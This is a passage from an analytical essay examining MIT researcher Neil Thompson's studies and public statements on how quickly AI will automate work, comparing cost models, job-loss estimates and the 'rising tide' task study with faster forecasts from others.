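share of labor saved = (*H*task − *H*AI) / (*H*task − *H*required)

Here *H*task is the uncertainty at the start, *H*AI is what remains after the AI system has done its part, and *H*required is what remains after a typical worker has done the job, since workers make mistakes too. The team fine-tuned a vision model in 80 configurations to find the cost of each level of accuracy. They estimate that a small system saves 80% of the labor on a choice between two categories, but only 35% on a choice among 500.

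The assumption that working time shrinks in step with uncertainty comes mainly from psychology experiments on reaction times and reading. It may not hold in a hospital, where a radiologist who receives a shortlist of diagnoses still has to examine the image. Li and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which AI predictions did not always make radiologists more accurate. The model could therefore overstate the savings from partial automation.

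When each firm builds its own systems, Li and colleagues find that 10.8% of vision-task compensation is worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. They do not reconcile the result with the earlier 23%, but many of the inputs changed:

| Input | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | $1,765,000, then $242,840 a year | About $2,140,000, then $295,000 a year |
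| Accuracy required | Worst error rate for a qualified worker | Typical error rate |
| New data and retraining | Once a year | Six times a year |
| Price of a training example | Based on survey answers | Based on workers' wages, with eight people labeling each example |
| Work that AI can replace | The whole vision task | Only the visual part of the task |
| Workers in each occupation at a firm | Same share for every occupation | Average mix for the firm's industry |

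The higher engineering costs are the same IBM figures adjusted for inflation. Requiring typical accuracy is stricter than requiring the minimum, and retraining every two months was the high-cost case in the 2024 tests. Counting only the visual part of a task also reduces the labor savings available to cover each system's cost.

Partial automation is unlikely to explain the fall from 23% to 10.8%, because it gives firms another way to use AI profitably. It could lower the total slightly where a firm that would have automated a whole task now automates most of it. The fall must therefore come mostly from the other changes, which suggests that the original figure was less certain than it appeared when its assumptions were tested one at a time.

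Sharing systems between firms matters even more in the successor paper. If firms in the same narrow industry share systems, 96.7% of vision-task compensation becomes worth automating, and if the whole economy shares them, 99.6% does. Full automation accounts for 95.8 percentage points of the 99.6%. This undercuts the team's message that partial automation will often be the lasting outcome. According to Krass, Fleming told a 2026 conference that full automation is limited to "a relatively small number of tasks". In the model, that holds when firms build their own systems but not when a supplier serves everyone. Li and colleagues note that companies such as OpenAI already sell language models this way, but that specialized services for whole industries are generally not yet available.

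Krass correctly reports the later paper's figure of "less than 4%" of US labor compensation but leaves out the condition that one system serves the whole economy. If 99.6% of vision-task compensation is less than 4% of all compensation, then the 10.8% that firms could automate on their own is less than about 0.43% of all compensation, close to the 2024 paper's 0.4%. Both papers start from the same list of 420 vision tasks, so if the later paper's economy-wide total is well above the 2024 paper's 1.6%, the difference must come from how they assign pay to tasks or from the newer wage data.

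### A faster forecast from the same group

Thompson and Li have also worked with the economist Danial Lashkari and Christina Qiu on a model of how adoption spreads. In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) project that 23% of US firms, employing 60% of workers, will have adopted computer vision by 2035. This 23% is a share of firms and is unrelated to the earlier figure. Thompson's MIT Sloan faculty page lists a July 2026 working paper by the same four people, "AI, Scale, and Task-Based Theories of Automation".

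In the model, differences in scale explain about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over people, which supports the emphasis on size. In a March 2026 draft, Lashkari, Li, Qiu and Thompson put that share at roughly three-quarters.

Yet Lashkari and colleagues describe the spread of automation as rapid. They start from how many firms used computer vision in 2023, which avoids an awkward result in Li and colleagues' model, where more than 99.99% of firms adopt nothing if they have to build their own systems. Lashkari and colleagues also base fixed costs on the computing needed to train a model, so smaller firms can afford to automate as computing gets cheaper. In the 2024 paper, engineers and data make up most of the fixed cost, so cheaper computing matters much less.

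## What Thompson means by gradual

Since January 2024, Thompson has described AI's effect on work as gradual, but he has used the word for three different claims. He argues that firms will adopt AI slowly, because many systems cost more than the workers they would replace. He and his co-authors also argued in 2024 that AI would destroy fewer jobs each year than ordinary business does. Since 2026 he has also argued that AI's abilities improve steadily across many tasks instead of jumping in a few.

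Each claim could be true without the others. AI could improve steadily and still put people out of work quickly, and firms could be slow to use a technology that improves in sudden jumps.

### Slow adoption

The main evidence for slow adoption is the cost model behind the 23% figure. Language models have lower fixed costs, so Thompson now relies more on other obstacles to explain why their adoption would be slow.

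At Brookings in June 2026, Thompson described several problems that can offset or delay the gains from AI. Programmers write code faster with AI, but their colleagues can take longer to review it, and he said the gains and the extra work had been roughly equal. He also cited research by Kristina McElheran and colleagues on manufacturers, whose efficiency fell when they first adopted AI because it disrupted processes they had already optimized. Their efficiency later recovered. Thompson said his own group had found a similar dip in profit margins among S&P 500 companies outside the technology sector.

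The cost of high accuracy is another obstacle. In a January 2026 podcast with the economist David Autor, *AI and Our Time at Work*, Thompson said that many businesses set out to fully automate a process and then find it "just too expensive", according to MIT Sloan's *What 2 MIT experts are thinking about AI and work*.

But the high cost of full automation protects less work than this suggests. At Brookings, Thompson described an insurance company that wanted AI to price car damage from customers' photos. The system never matched the company's staff, so the company had it fill in a form for an employee to correct. Thompson said this made the process eight to ten times as efficient. If he meant claims handled per hour of work, the same number of claims would need only an eighth to a tenth of the labor, even with an employee checking each one.

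### Job loss and ordinary churn

Svanberg and colleagues based their claim about yearly job loss on US Census Bureau figures. Between 2017 and 2019, an average of 11% of jobs in private-sector establishments disappeared each year. This is the job destruction rate, the share of jobs lost in the ordinary course of business before counting new ones. Employers created more jobs than they destroyed, for an average net gain of 1.6%.

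The team then simulated how much visual work machines would take over each year. They assumed that costs fall by 50% a year and that firms automate every task in the year it becomes economically attractive. In the simulation's peak years, workers lose 6–8% of vision-task compensation, which is below 11%.

The beginning is an exception, because the 23% of vision-task compensation already worth automating had only recently become so. Svanberg and colleagues expected "a significant shock to the labor market" as firms automated those tasks. If firms had automated all of them in one year, the loss would have been more than twice the 11% benchmark. In another simulation, where suppliers sell shared systems to many firms, yearly losses rise above 11% only briefly, if at all.

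These percentages have different denominators. The 11% is a share of all private-sector jobs, while the 6–8% is a share of the pay for visual work, which is only 1.6% of labor compensation. The 6–8% is therefore at most about 0.13% of all compensation. Putting both figures on the same base makes the effect of computer vision look far smaller than in the paper's comparison.

That total is low because it covers only one kind of AI, and several kinds may arrive together. If the same peak rate applied to a quarter of all work, the share Briggs expects AI to automate eventually, AI would remove 1.5–2% of labor compensation a year.

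That is still far below 11%, but a much smaller loss could stop employment from growing. Employers in those years created about 12.6 jobs for every 11 they destroyed, so an extra loss of 1.6% a year would be enough if AI losses came on top of the usual ones and led to no new jobs.

Svanberg and colleagues leave open how much AI automation would add to existing job destruction. They expect at least some increase, but think much of the AI automation will happen where older kinds of automation are already replacing people, so the combined job losses would be smaller than the sum of the two taken separately.

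Losing a job to automation may also be worse than losing one to ordinary turnover. A cook whose restaurant closes can look for the same work at another, but a worker whose main task has become cheaper to automate may find that every large employer has automated it.

The job destruction rate also doesn't count people whom firms never hire. Svanberg and colleagues cite a finding by Acemoglu and colleagues that workplaces exposed to AI cut back on hiring for non-AI positions. A hiring freeze reduces job creation but leaves the job destruction rate unchanged, so the 2024 comparison is weak evidence about the prospects of people looking for their first job.

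### A rising tide of ability

The claim about steady improvement comes from a study that Thompson co-wrote. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways that AI could take over work. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it improves on most tasks at once. At Brookings, Thompson compared workers to people on a seashore. A wave can drench them without warning, but if the water rises slowly, they can see how deep it is and move.

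The idea of a crashing wave comes from work by METR, an organization that measures AI abilities. METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the models complete about half the time. One of the main researchers wrote in METR (2026) that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, but warned that people overstate the precision of the measurements. On METR's tasks, mostly in software and research, success falls steeply as tasks get longer. A modest improvement can therefore make models able to do a whole group of longer tasks.

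Mertens and colleagues tested whether ordinary office work follows the same pattern. They used GPT-4 to select 11,768 tasks from the O*NET database, all of them tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information. Then 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of no more than 700 words each.

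The graders had at least six months' experience in the occupation, and nobody told them that AI had written the answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 9. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits as minimally sufficient, an 8 meant average quality, and a 9 meant superior quality. The July 2026 version of the study covers 60,845 evaluations of 6,648 tasks.

| Quality without edits | Success rate, all models | Time for the best models' failure rate to halve | Projected success on most tasks by 2030 |
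|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | 2.2 to 2.8 years | 88–97% |
| Average | About 50% | 2.3 to 3.1 years | 85–96% |
| Superior | 27% | 3.2 to 4.5 years | 78–91% |

The first version, from March 2026, used just over 17,000 evaluations and projected that by 2029 AI would have success rates of 80–95% at minimally sufficient quality on most tasks.

The strongest evidence for a rising tide is that task length had little effect on success. The team estimates that making a task ten times longer lowers a 60% success rate to about 53%. With the steeper slope they calculated from METR's data, the rate would fall to about 34%. Newer models also beat older ones by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and in most groups of occupations. Success at the minimally sufficient level ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

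Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference from METR. Removing the shortest tasks barely changed METR's slope. Errors in the graders' estimates of task length would explain the difference only if those estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.5. The team thinks the difference more likely comes from the kind of work, since METR's tasks have more clear-cut answers than most office work.

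The study's design suggests another explanation. In a real job, a week-long task may consist mostly of finding information, talking to colleagues and working through files. If a 150-word prompt supplies the results of that work, the rest may be little harder than a one-hour task. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that self-contained examples leave out such work, though they kept only examples that the graders considered realistic and representative. Their laboratory, MIT FutureTech, also notes in its press release *New MIT research overturns prior view* that AI still fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

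A smooth average can also hide sudden jumps. Suppose AI always fails at ten tasks, and then each year starts to succeed every time at one more of them. The average success rate rises by a steady ten percentage points a year, but the workers doing each task still experience a crashing wave. The study used at most two examples of each task, too few to rule this out. Saccocio and Thompson acknowledge that their two-thirds success rate could mean that AI does some tasks well every time and others badly. The results are therefore better evidence against sudden jumps across whole occupational groups than against jumps in particular tasks.

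### Whether that pace is slow

A rising tide can be fast, as this one is. The best models of mid-2024 succeeded at a task of typical length about 57% of the time. A rise to around 90% by 2030 would take less than seven years. Mertens and colleagues call the improvement rapid and warn of possible "substantial labor market disruption in the near future". Only near-perfect success rates are further off, perhaps in 2035 for work of average quality if the trend holds.

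Some coverage of the study missed this. The Axios article *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* opens with the claim that AI will not replace workers en masse, which the study did not test. But Axios also pointed out that "good enough" work is not necessarily reliable, citing an error-filled report that the consultancy Deloitte produced with AI for a Canadian province.

*Rising Tides*, a Substack essay written with help from the AI model Claude, praises the study's methods but criticizes its framing. It also criticizes an upbeat summary for omitting the researchers' repeated point that near-perfect performance may be years away. The second criticism is fair for work where mistakes have serious consequences, but many tasks don't need near-perfect results.

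Lead author Matthias Mertens told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that success rates do not show what share of tasks firms can or should automate today, and that the gradual change "gives us time". In practice, the information that the researchers put in each prompt may be hard to collect or subject to regulation. The study also leaves out the cost of using AI.

Mertens and colleagues describe their projections as an upper bound, because spending on computing cannot keep growing at recent rates. That is reasonable if nothing else speeds up progress. But the newest model in the study dates from August 2025, so the data cannot show whether progress accelerated in 2026.

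### How Thompson's message changed

In January 2024, Thompson based his case for gradual change almost entirely on cost. He told CNN, "It's not going to happen immediately" (Thorbecke, *We may not lose our jobs to robots so quickly*). He told MIT IDE that significant automation would come within a few years, but that much of it "could easily take a decade or so". NYSSCPA (2024) reported his comment to CNBC that many tasks would not be worth automating "for years or even decades".

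The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab funded the 2024 paper, and one of its authors worked at IBM. Fortune (2024) reported the funding, but no one raised it with Thompson in CNN's article or MIT IDE's interview. Because IBM sells AI, it might like the message that workers have time to adapt, but it would have less reason to advertise that most vision systems cost too much.

In October 2025, US employers announced more than 150,000 job cuts and attributed about 50,000 of them to AI. Vox asked Thompson about these figures in an interview, *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025), which the website QOSHE reposted. He thought AI probably did explain cuts in some kinds of work, such as customer service, but doubted that it could do as much as the figures would require. He suspected that some companies were blaming AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, or were cutting jobs in advance of using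 it.

An 11% annual job destruction rate applied to the 151 million workers in the Iceberg Index would mean well over a million lost jobs in an ordinary month. The 50,000 cuts are small by comparison, though the two counts use different methods.

At Brookings in June 2026, Thompson said that AI adoption would be slower than technology companies claim. He said he had been more pessimistic than most people a year earlier but was now "a little more optimistic". Part of that shift came from the public becoming more pessimistic, since he was comparing himself with other people. He saw "a real potential for disruption" in particular occupations but thought AI was unlikely to wipe out white-collar work as a whole. He worried more about the long run, when owners of AI systems could take a growing share of income from workers.

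Thompson returned to the cost argument on a podcast in October. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, he said that adoption still lags behind AI's ability and that the fixed costs of putting AI to work favor large firms. A month later, Saccocio and Thompson wrote that generative AI has lower fixed costs. The two claims are consistent if most of the remaining cost comes from fitting AI into a business, which a company has to do even when the model is cheap.

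Thompson has consistently held that firms compare costs before they automate, and that policymakers have time to prepare. But the estimate of that time has shrunk, from a decade or more for vision systems in 2024 to "a limited but potentially valuable window of several years" in the 2026 study. The two estimates are compatible because the older one concerned adoption and the newer one concerns AI's ability, a difference that a worker who heard "gradual" both times could easily miss.

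### Forecasts of faster change

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects much faster job losses. According to MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025), he predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. KRDO reported that he warned in May 2025 of a dramatic spike in unemployment.

This forecast is about adoption as well as ability, because AI eliminates jobs only when employers use it to replace workers. In 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings found that AI was disrupting the labor market no more than the internet or personal computers had. That is evidence against a large effect by then, but we can infer little from it about 2027. Employers could also start by making fewer job offers to beginners, well before the losses affected total employment.

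The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts what AI will be able to do. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), all its authors expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. They put the chance at 35% to 65% that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one laboratory.

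If they are right, the projections by Mertens and colleagues are no longer an upper bound, because AI would be speeding up its own improvement. Thompson's cost argument is also weakest for AI research. AI labs build the models, already have much of the data they need and pay researchers very high salaries, so they have more to gain from automation than a bakery does.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave about a 20% chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. Both estimates come from a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as "AI researchers debate what we should do next" (November 2026). Even 2040 is only fourteen years after that discussion, far less time than workers had to move from farms to factories.

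An AI that could replace top researchers in 2027 would not automatically replace bakers or claims adjusters that year. Their employers would still have to buy it, connect it to their records, check its work and accept responsibility for its mistakes. But a more capable AI can also be cheaper to adopt. Engineers' pay was one of the largest costs in the 2024 model, and an AI that could build and maintain a firm's systems would remove much of that cost.
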